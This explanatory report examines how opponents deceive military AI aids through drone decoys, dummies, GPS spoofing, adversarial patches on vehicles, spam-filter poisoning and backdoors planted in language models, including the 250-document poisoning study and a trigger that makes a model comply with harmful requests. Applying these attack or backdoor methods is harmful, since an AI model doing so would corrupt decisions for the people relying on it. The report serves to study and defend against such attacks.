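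All these figures come from one side in the war, which has to tell decoys from armed drones to produce them, and the decoys make that difficult. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) warned that decoys complicated its own estimates. Anokhin's table applies the same armed share of 59 percent to all its months before September 2025, so it cannot show whether the mix changed during that time. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calculated a decoy share of 38 percent for December 2025, close to Anokhin's 40 percent. But it also worked from the Ukrainian Air Force's reports, so its figure does not independently confirm Anokhin's.

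### What a decoy costs the defender

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 attack drone at $50,000 to $70,000. It also reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. Maurin puts the decoys at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $2,500 decoy spends 200 times what the attacker spent. A defender who uses the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin prices at $2,500, spends about as much as the attacker. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

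Decoys can do harm even when the defender knows what share of tracks they make up. Suppose an armed drone that gets through does $200,000 of damage on average. A track with a 60 percent chance of being armed then has an expected loss of $120,000, so a defender with a $2,500 interceptor should shoot at it. Over many nights, about 40 percent of those sensible shots will hit decoys. The attacker gains as long as the defender can't tell decoys from armed drones in time, even if the defender has no false beliefs.

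According to official figures for December 2025, Ukraine recorded 4,245 interceptions, but Russia launched only 3,065 armed drones, so at least 1,180 of the interceptions, or 28 percent, involved decoys. If armed drones caused all 886 recorded hits, the number of intercepted decoys rises to 2,066, nearly half of all interceptions. However, hits and interceptions in Anokhin's table add up exactly to launches in every month. The interceptions may therefore include drones that crashed or were diverted by jamming, and the defenders may not have fired at some of the decoys counted.

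It is harder to say whether decoys help the armed drones get through. On 5–6 December, when most of the drones were decoys, only 20 percent of the armed drones hit something. In some raids of 100 to 200 drones a day, the figure was 70 to 80 percent. This comparison isn't a fair test of decoys, because short flights to targets near the front or the border leave less time to intercept, and the largest attacks usually include missiles. Anokhin thinks the drones' more important role in those attacks is to exhaust the defences so that the far more expensive missiles get through. A better test would compare missile hits on similar targets in attacks with and without decoys.

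Decoys can expose defenders as well as absorb fire. Andriy Kovalenko, who heads a Ukrainian government centre against disinformation, said in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* that the drones locate fire teams, missile systems and radar stations. Shooting at one can therefore reveal the shooter's position. Some decoys carry small explosive charges, as Anokhin notes, so a crew that recognises a Gerbera still can't safely ignore it.

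Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who said that Russia had also begun mounting mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile on armed Shahed drones to intimidate aircrews and attract interceptor units. Ukraine had first seen a Shahed with a real R-60 in late 2025, so pilots have to take the mock-ups seriously.

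### Dummies left in plain sight

On the ground, a decoy can work by being easy to find. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had discovered a dummy launcher at a Russian position. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, explained that Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon after Russian artillery fires. The first one they find may be a dummy in the open, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing and hid the working tank in a separate shelter.

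This tactic only requires a dummy convincing enough that an operator looking for the source of the fire stops searching. An aid that reports the most likely match within a search area can be fooled in the same way, because the exposed dummy may match better than a real gun under a net. The brigade could publish its video because it had recognised the dummy. Dummies that succeed don't appear in such footage, so the reports show how the tactic works but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

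Brüggmann (2026) reported in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* on 27 November that Russia had imported inflatable aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other equipment worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China. The evidence is a customs code, spotted by the trade-data platform Import Genius, that points to plastic sheeting instead of steel. According to Brüggmann, the newer dummies reproduce the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. If so, an operator who checks a suspicious photograph with a thermal camera may still mistake a decoy for a real vehicle.

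### Decoys meant for software

In early November 2026, Russian forces began placing mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied territory to look like the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) cites analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, who thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets on their own. They inferred this from photographs and video, and the report does not describe any drone attacking a mannequin.

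The Pentagon wants to deceive software with fake behaviour instead of fake objects. A mobile phone gives off metadata, such as its location and device identifiers, which an intelligence service can use to learn a person's routine. A departure from that routine may reveal that something unusual is about to happen. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a US Defense Department request to small businesses for AI-generated "personalities" that would make decoy phones behave like those of real people and fool an enemy's AI. If the method worked, the enemy's software would be processing genuine network records of people who don't exist. Companies could apply from 23 September to 21 October 2026. The request shows that the department wants this capability, but it is not evidence that the method works.

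Maurin, who served with Ukrainian forces at Pokrovsk, saw a false radio call make Russian soldiers change their behaviour. He writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to claim that the effect had been observed. That makes his concession more believable, but it is also a reason for caution about his broader case that armies should use decoys at every level.

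A mannequin in a helmet might fool an image classifier because it resembles a soldier to almost any observer, whereas painted patterns that exploit a quirk in one model can look meaningless to people. But a mannequin is also cold and still, so a drone with a thermal camera or a few seconds of video could distinguish it from a soldier. Researchers could find out how well mannequins work by flying the drones over a known mixture of soldiers and mannequins and counting how often they select each. Until such results appear, evidence that decoys draw fire from air-defence crews does not show that they fool automated classifiers.

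### How a decoy loses its value

Maurin expects a new false signature to work best when defenders first encounter it. Once they have confirmed examples, they can train a system to recognise it. Suppose 100 drones are incoming, of which 60 are armed and 40 are decoys. From wreckage and recordings, the defenders discover a flicker in the radar echo that 32 of the decoys show but only three of the armed drones do. Three of the 35 drones with the flicker are armed (9 percent), compared with 57 of the 65 without it (88 percent). A crew short of missiles can therefore fire first at the drones without the flicker.

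The attacker can respond by putting warheads in 12 of the 32 flickering decoys. Then 15 of the 35 flickering drones (43 percent) are armed, and the crew can no longer accept the risk of letting them pass. An aid that still used the old figure of 9 percent would recommend holding fire, even though it recognised the flicker perfectly.

The air war changed quickly in 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, found that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May, after which Russian launches fell. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's interception rate dropped. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian launches in November, about 44 percent of them jets. A slow foam decoy can imitate only the slower armed drones,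 because even with a perfect radar echo it flies too slowly to pass for a jet.

### How a receiver can accept a false position

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as one for the American Global Positioning System (GPS), works out its position from the travel time of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time. The receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is less accurate than the satellites' clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres, so it has to solve for the clock error as well:

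measured distance = true distance to the satellite + speed of light × clock error

There are four unknowns, three for position and one for time, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Satellite navigation signals are faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, and the patterns that identify civilian GPS signals are public. A nearby transmitter can therefore produce a stronger signal with the expected pattern. Spoofing means sending such a signal so that the receiver accepts it as genuine. If all the false signals fit one invented location, they agree with one another as well as real ones would, so a check for inconsistency among the satellites will not detect them. Jamming drowns out the real signals, and the receiver shows that it has no position.

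Military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate than civilian ones. A digital signature could protect civilian signals. Europe's Galileo satellites now transmit one, but it helps only receivers that check it.

### The 2012 drone demonstration

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team invited by the US Department of Homeland Security spoofed the GPS receiver of a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as unmodified, about five feet long and of a kind that police forces used. It hovered some 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away, and its receiver accepted them at once. When the false signals made the drone appear to be rising, its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot stood ready to take over.

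False GPS signals could still mislead the drone about its height, even though it had an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, because its navigation software, a Kalman filter, used the vertical speed from GPS. A Kalman filter predicts where the vehicle should be from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with new measurements, weighting each by its expected accuracy. Say the drone is hovering at 18 metres and the false signals report a climb of 2 metres per second. After one second the filter predicts 20 metres, while the altimeter correctly reads 18. The filter treats the disagreement as ordinary error, so with equal weights it estimates 19 metres, and the controller, set to hold 18, lowers the drone.

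This kind of controller steers the estimated position toward the commanded one, so a ground display that shows only the estimate could look almost normal while the drone sinks. The camera feed might reveal the difference, and researchers have since tested whether operators notice it.

The team achieved short-term control in three dimensions, far less than stealing a drone and landing it elsewhere would take. To sustain control, an attacker would need to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and predict how its controller would react. Shepard and colleagues thought an attacker could easily crash a drone but would find it hard to steer one precisely. They also called Iran's claim to have captured a CIA drone by spoofing in December 2011 "highly questionable". Even so, they judged that cheaper commercial equipment could disrupt a civilian drone's navigation.

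### One false position in many products

Most systems that use a satellite position pass it on to other systems or people. Many aircraft broadcast their identity, position and velocity about once a second through a system called ADS-B, so that controllers and other aircraft can track them. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the position and velocity come from satellite navigation combined with other onboard sensors. If the aircraft's receiver accepts a false position and the other sensors don't correct it, the aircraft will broadcast the wrong position, and everyone who receives the message will have the same error.

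Suppose the two crossings at the river are 3 kilometres apart, and a false signal shifts the drone's coordinates 3 kilometres west. The aid places the eastern vehicles at the western crossing, assigns them to the unit there and raises its estimate of the threat in the west. A second drone that receives the same signal also reports the vehicles at the western crossing. Averaging 100 readings cuts a random error of 5 metres to about half a metre, but it doesn't reduce the 3-kilometre shift, because every reading is shifted the same way.

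The officer might see five products that all point west: two sets of photographs, a vehicle map, a unit report and a threat estimate. If they were independent, and each was three times as likely to point west when the attack was coming there as when it was not, together they would raise the probability of a western attack from 50 to 99.6 percent. Since all five depend on one false signal, they should count for no more than a single product, which would justify at most 75 percent. False navigation signals can also make clocks wrong. Shepard and colleagues pointed out that communications networks, financial centres and power grids take their time from GPS. An aid that sorts reports by their time stamps could put events in the wrong order.

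Ships broadcast their positions through a similar system, AIS, which observers on land use to follow traffic at sea. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the research organisation C4ADS identified 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian ships, in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing had affected about 1,500 flights a day that August, up from 300 in January. Neither count covers 2026, and both over-represent conspicuous cases. A ship that appears at an inland airport is obviously misplaced, but a shift of a few hundred metres along a busy channel could easily escape notice. A false ship position also doesn't prove that the ship's receiver was deceived, because a crew that wants to hide a port call can transmit an invented position itself.

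## Patterns designed to fool image recognition

An opponent can use decoys to show a camera false objects, or send false navigation signals that make real objects appear to be in the wrong place. An opponent can also change the surface of a vehicle in full view so that software misreads it. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model misreads it, usually in a way that a person would ignore.

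### How a small change crosses the decision boundary

An image classifier uses the brightness values of a picture to compute a score for each possible label, then reports the label with the highest score. Pictures that score equally for two labels form the decision boundary between those labels. Training puts most ordinary pictures of tanks on one side of the boundary and most ordinary pictures of trucks on the other, but a picture that looks like a tank to a person can still fall on the truck side.

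A very simple image classifier might work on pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "truck". Suppose a photograph of a tank has a total of +5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 10, to −5, so the classifier labels the picture a truck. A person would see the same tank, perhaps with a faint grain. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1.

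Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the model can still calculate how each pixel affects its error. The standard formula for the attack is

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while the attacker instead adjusts the picture to raise it. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the attacker may use. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel, which is 0.01 in the example. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites earlier work on attackers who go beyond this limit. For example, a soldier painting a tank has no reason to keep the paint invisible.

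An attacker who can't examine the model can train a substitute and use it to design a pattern that may fool both. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), examined whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide objects from the US military's AI. In one experiment, the researchers trained a simple model to sort small photographs. It sorted 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. Secrecy therefore gave very little protection in this experiment, though the attacker could edit every pixel.

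### From altered pixels to printed patches

The first adversarial examples were altered image files. Szegedy and colleagues first showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network give wrong labels with high confidence, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). To use this method, an opponent would have to break into the defender's computer network. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical companion to the RAND study, notes that an intruder could do far more destructive things there than alter images.

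An attacker can use a printed pattern to fool image recognition without breaking into the system. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that the attack still worked, though less well. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which doesn't have to be faint and can use any colours, but must fit inside a limited area such as a car roof. Because attackers can't know exactly how the patch will appear on camera, they usually design it to raise the model's average loss over many pictures while varying the patch's size, rotation and brightness at random. Later designers also favoured colours that a printer can reproduce and smooth areas that survive printing, and some covered whole vehicles with a pattern.

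A pattern that has to work in many pictures is much weaker than one made for a single picture. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) simulated roof decals on vehicles seen from a drone. The main target was a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. When each of 24 pictures had its own decal, with no limit on the colours, all 24 attacks succeeded, and the model lost 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. When all vehicles had the same printable decal, the attack succeeded in ten of the 24 pictures, and the model lost only 3 percent of those pixels. A picture of a detector failing may therefore show a pattern that would not work in other pictures.

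### Tests on vehicles

Any sheet of paper on a car roof hides part of the car, so a fair test compares the designed pattern with a random one of the same size. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, and the RAND team both made this comparison by digitally inserting patches into aerial photographs. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The two teams calculated it differently, so scores can be compared only within a row.

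| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, cars | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, cars, larger patch | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, Humvee, larger patch | 71 | 71 | 2 |

In the Humvee test, the patch mostly added false detections to the picture, while the detector kept finding the Humvee. The companion paper reports that average recall, which reflects how many of the real vehicles the detector found, fell only from 77 to 73. The result can still look as if the detector stopped finding the Humvee, and the RAND report describes the digital attacks as cutting detection rates to nearly zero.

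Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests of printed patches seen from above. They put paper patches about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, or long strips on the ground around them, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They knew everything about the detector. With the patterns in place, its average confidence that an object was present fell to between 20 and 75 percent of the normal level, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch. The strips had worked better than the roof patches in digital tests but did worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because small placement errors matter more for the strips, while a roof patch moves with the car.

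The outdoor test had no printed random patch for comparison. In the digital version, random roof patches lowered the detector's confidence by 29 percent in one location and 51 percent in the other, compared with 71 and 88 percent for the designed patches, so covering the roof with any pattern may explain part of the outdoor effect. Woo and Lee's 2026 paper also reports outdoor results, but its results and video frame counts exactly match those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers provide only one physical test.

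The RAND team filmed a Jeep in the Mojave Desert from a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches up to 1.2 metres square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Without patches, all three detectors in the report located the Jeep in most frames. With patches, some detectors drew two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole, but only when the drone was below about 100 feet. According to the companion paper, the patches did not work as intended in any frame. Close-up phone pictures of the same patches did produce false detections, which suggests that distance and light caused much of the failure.

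More recent tests with model cars also gave conflicting results. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model with a printed pattern and pushed detectors' confidence below 50 percent in 66 to 73 percent of cases, about ten percentage points less often than in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast cars and photographed them from the equivalent of about 21 to 49 metres at full scale. The detector found the car in all 21 pictures with the decals and all 21 without them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed an 18-centimetre printed car on projected aerial photographs. The detector's confidence stayed below 55 percent for one kind of camouflage and below 22 percent for another, but there were too few pictures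 to estimate a success rate reliably.

The decal failed 21 times in a row, but a decal that worked 13.3 percent of the time would still do so in about one series out of 20. Shrestha and colleagues had predicted a 12.1 percent success rate from simulation, so their test could not show that printing had weakened the decal. They also warn against applying their 13.3 percent limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

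### Distance, angle, weather and unknown models

Decals work less well from higher up because each camera pixel covers more ground. When a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a decal two metres wide is about 36 pixels across, and the camera averages away its fine detail. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations of a near-vertical view, the decal's success rate was 69 percent at heights of 19–30 metres and 4 percent at 50–63 metres. Across all heights, the rate fell from 29 percent when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when the view was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Time of day mattered less, with rates between 11 and 17 percent.

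Bad weather alone can lower the detector's score. In Woo and Lee's digital test, simulated weather cut the score from 56 to 34 on pictures with no patch, while the score with the designed roof patch stayed at 6 or 7. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable hull pattern against detectors for uncrewed boats. When the attacker knew the detector, the detector missed 18 to 23 percent of the boats it had found without the pattern, and severe glare or spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. When the attacker did not know the detector, the miss rate was at most 16.7 percent.

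An attacker may be able to fool an unknown model, but would struggle to predict whether a particular pattern will work. Shrestha and colleagues' decal succeeded in 15 percent of cases against the segmentation model they designed it for and in 2 percent against a larger version of the same model. Against an unrelated model it succeeded in 78 percent, although they describe that model's share of usable test pictures as anomalous. Against four object detectors, the decal did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary decal of the same size. The scale-model camouflage, which its designers optimised against four detectors at once, was slightly more successful against detectors outside that group.

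### Could an army use such patterns?

RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An enemy would need to know a lot about the model and could not control the camera's height or angle. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, at the distances from which surveillance aircraft can operate, a patch might have to be the size of a football field. They also argued that a pattern that fools the detector in 99 percent of video frames would still reveal a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This follows for video at 30 frames per second if the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. But a pattern seen from one angle could fool the detector for an aircraft's whole pass, so the errors may come in long runs.

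The desert test is weaker evidence for RAND's conclusion than it first appears. Hartnett and colleagues designed one patch to cover an area 48 metres wide in satellite pictures, then printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. In their own check, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to remove its effect, and they had varied the size at random when designing only one of their eight patches. Du and colleagues matched the patch to its real size on a car, which probably explains much of the difference. They also designed their patches on photographs of the street and car park where they tested them, taken from the same heights, which a wartime enemy often couldn't do. Together, the two tests suggest that a printed pattern can work against a known model at a known distance of some tens of metres, but they give little reason to expect it to work against a camera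 whose position the enemy can't predict.

RAND's argument about alternatives doesn't depend on the desert test. An army that wants to hide a vehicle can use a net or a building, which also hides it from people. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that an attacker with access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. RAND left the use of patterns to create false targets for later work, so its conclusion applies only to hiding real ones.

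DARPA set up a programme called SABER to test such attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack real systems. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* described a plan lasting about two years, with nine months of exercises on self-driving ground vehicles and then a similar period on drones. The red team may attack sensors, data links and software as well as the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) said the team would have to consider effects on several sensors, not just one.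 The ground vehicles carry laser scanners as well as cameras, and the drones carry thermal cameras, so a printed pattern alone may not be enough. These documents describe a plan, and only the results of the exercises could confirm or overturn RAND's conclusion.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite photographs from 2023 showed car tyres spread over the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Many observers thought the tyres were makeshift protection against small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them differently, saying that tyres on the wings make it hard for image-matching software to recognise an aircraft. Such software compares a camera's image with stored pictures of a target, so covering the edges and markings of a wing could plausibly spoil the match.

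The photographs show that the tyres were there, and Moore's remark is good evidence that US officials took the image-matching explanation seriously. Neither shows what Russia intended or whether the tyres ever caused a weapon to miss. A convincing test would compare how often the same software recognises the same aircraft with and without tyres, at the angles from which a weapon would approach. Tyres differ from the patterns in the experiments because laying them out requires no knowledge of the model. If they work, they are one of the cheap alternatives that RAND expected an enemy to prefer.

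### What the defences guarantee

Adversarial training creates adversarial examples while the model is learning and teaches it the correct labels for them. Researchers measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still gets right after an attacker has searched for the worst change within the limit ε. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a robust accuracy of about 74 percent on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RAND used, compared with about 94 percent on ordinary pictures. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. RAND's undefended model scored 8 percent under attack, but RAND used a different attack, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

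Researchers measure robust accuracy using the attacks they tried, so a better attack could lower it. Training a model on one kind of change also doesn't ensure that it will withstand another. But such training can quickly remedy a trick that the defender has already seen. Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score to 56.

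A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described a widely used method. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of at least one half, no change smaller than

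R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The defender estimates p from samples, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.

This method measures the size of a change by squaring the change in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A decal that covers 30 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3 has a size of about 13, roughly 20 times the bound, so the guarantee would not cover it. Shrestha and colleagues list certified methods made for patches, but these depend on a limit on the patch's size, which a vehicle painted all over would exceed. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the original answer may have been wrong.

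Input screening looks for suspicious regions and removes, smooths or flags them before the model gives its answer. An attacker who knows how the screen works can design a pattern to pass it, so screening offers no general guarantee. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable decals are harder to find than the patterns researchers usually use to test screens, because decals contain less fine detail, but they did not test this. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark in which how well a method located patches did not reliably predict how well the detector worked afterwards. Screening can also make the model less accurate on unaltered images. When RAND shuffled the pixels before classification, attacks became much less effective, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell by 20 percent.

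RAND also recommended running detectors on the same picture at several sizes, because a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. Explanations of the model's answers may help an analyst notice a strange result, but they make a model more transparent without making it more robust, as Shaza Arif wrote in The Forge, an Australian military journal.

### Why high confidence is no warning

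Many classifiers turn their scores into a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. For the simple classifier above, a common formula is

confidence in "tank" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The original total of +5 gives 99.3 percent confidence in "tank". After the attack, the total is −5, which gives 99.3 percent confidence in "truck". An operator who checks only answers below 90 percent would accept both. The confidence depends only on how far the total is from the boundary, so the operator can't use it to tell whether someone arranged the pixels to produce that total.

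A detector usually shows only objects whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so an attack that hides an object leaves the operator no low score to prompt a check. In the successful attacks that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, vehicles' confidence scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the threshold. The operator would see an empty road. A threshold of 0.4 would have kept those vehicles on the screen but produced more false detections elsewhere.

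Such patterns often don't fool people who can see the image. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, pointed out that surveillance systems may analyse images on the sensor and pass on only the results. An operator who doubts a report that the road is empty may then have no original image to check.

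## Poisoned training data and planted text

An adversarial pattern works on a trained model. An opponent can also act earlier, by poisoning the model's training data, or later, by planting text that the aid will read while preparing an answer.

Poisoning can lower a model's accuracy on everything. It can also leave overall accuracy almost unchanged but add a backdoor, which is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Planted text affects only the answers the aid produces with that text in its input, and it doesn't change the model.

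The enemy at the river could swap the labels on thousands of training photographs, so that the aid confuses tanks with trucks everywhere. To plant a backdoor, it would instead add photographs, labelled "truck", of tanks with a white triangle on the hull, and then paint white triangles on its own tanks on the night of the crossing. Or it could leave the model unchanged and let the headquarters capture a false supply report for the aid to summarise.

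### False reports to a mail filter

Spammers have tried to poison spam filters in daily use. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described advanced spammer groups that reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from the reports. His team at Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Suppose users have reported one kind of message as spam 900 times and as legitimate 100 times, so a simple filter puts the chance of spam at 90 percent. Spammers then use 20 accounts to report the messages as legitimate 2,000 times. The estimate falls to 30 percent (900 of 3,000) and the messages get through. If the filter counts at most five reports per account, only 100 of the false reports count and the estimate stays at 82 percent (900 of 1,100). Bursztein recommended limits of this kind but noted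 that criminals trade accounts in bulk, which helps them get around the limits.

Bursztein did not report how far any of the attempts moved Gmail's filter. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter called SpamBayes useless while controlling only 1 percent of its training messages. They could also make it block particular messages that the victim wanted. The experiment did not include a provider watching for attacks.

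Two of Bursztein's other safeguards are to compare each newly trained filter with its predecessor and to release it only if it correctly sorts a fixed set of known messages. These checks can catch a general loss of accuracy, because it will appear in any fair sample, but they are much less useful against a backdoor.

### Why a backdoored aid passes its tests

An ordinary test measures how often a model is right on typical inputs. If none of 10,000 test photographs shows a tank with a white triangle, the backdoor never activates and the score doesn't reveal it. If one photograph does, the score falls by 0.01 percentage points. Testers could try to guess the trigger, but if it is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences.

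Even testing a phrase close to the trigger may fail to reveal the poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried phrases similar but not identical to their triggers, and the poisoned language models mostly behaved normally. In one set of experiments, the poisoned models also did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard language benchmarks.

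### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs when a language model learns from web text. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model in this study, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the kind the team used.

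The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

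The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

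Gibberish was a convenient target because the team could measure it without further training. It would be of little use to an opponent who wants a particular wrong decision, since an officer who received a page of random characters would know at once that something had failed. In the terms of the early Buffalo research, this is jamming rather than deception. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

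Souly and colleagues also tested two responses that were more selective, using existing models. In one test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In that second test, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Neither response is as subtle as a plausible but false threat estimate, and the team did not establish whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples.

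They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* disputes the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters, concluding that their share of the training data matters instead. Its attack made a model praise Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, and worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. That comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, because 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough for the full effect. But it does suggest that a defender shouldn't treat 250 as a safety threshold for every kind of poison.

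### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean data. This is surprising because one might expect clean data to weaken a poison or, as in the 250-document study, to make little difference.

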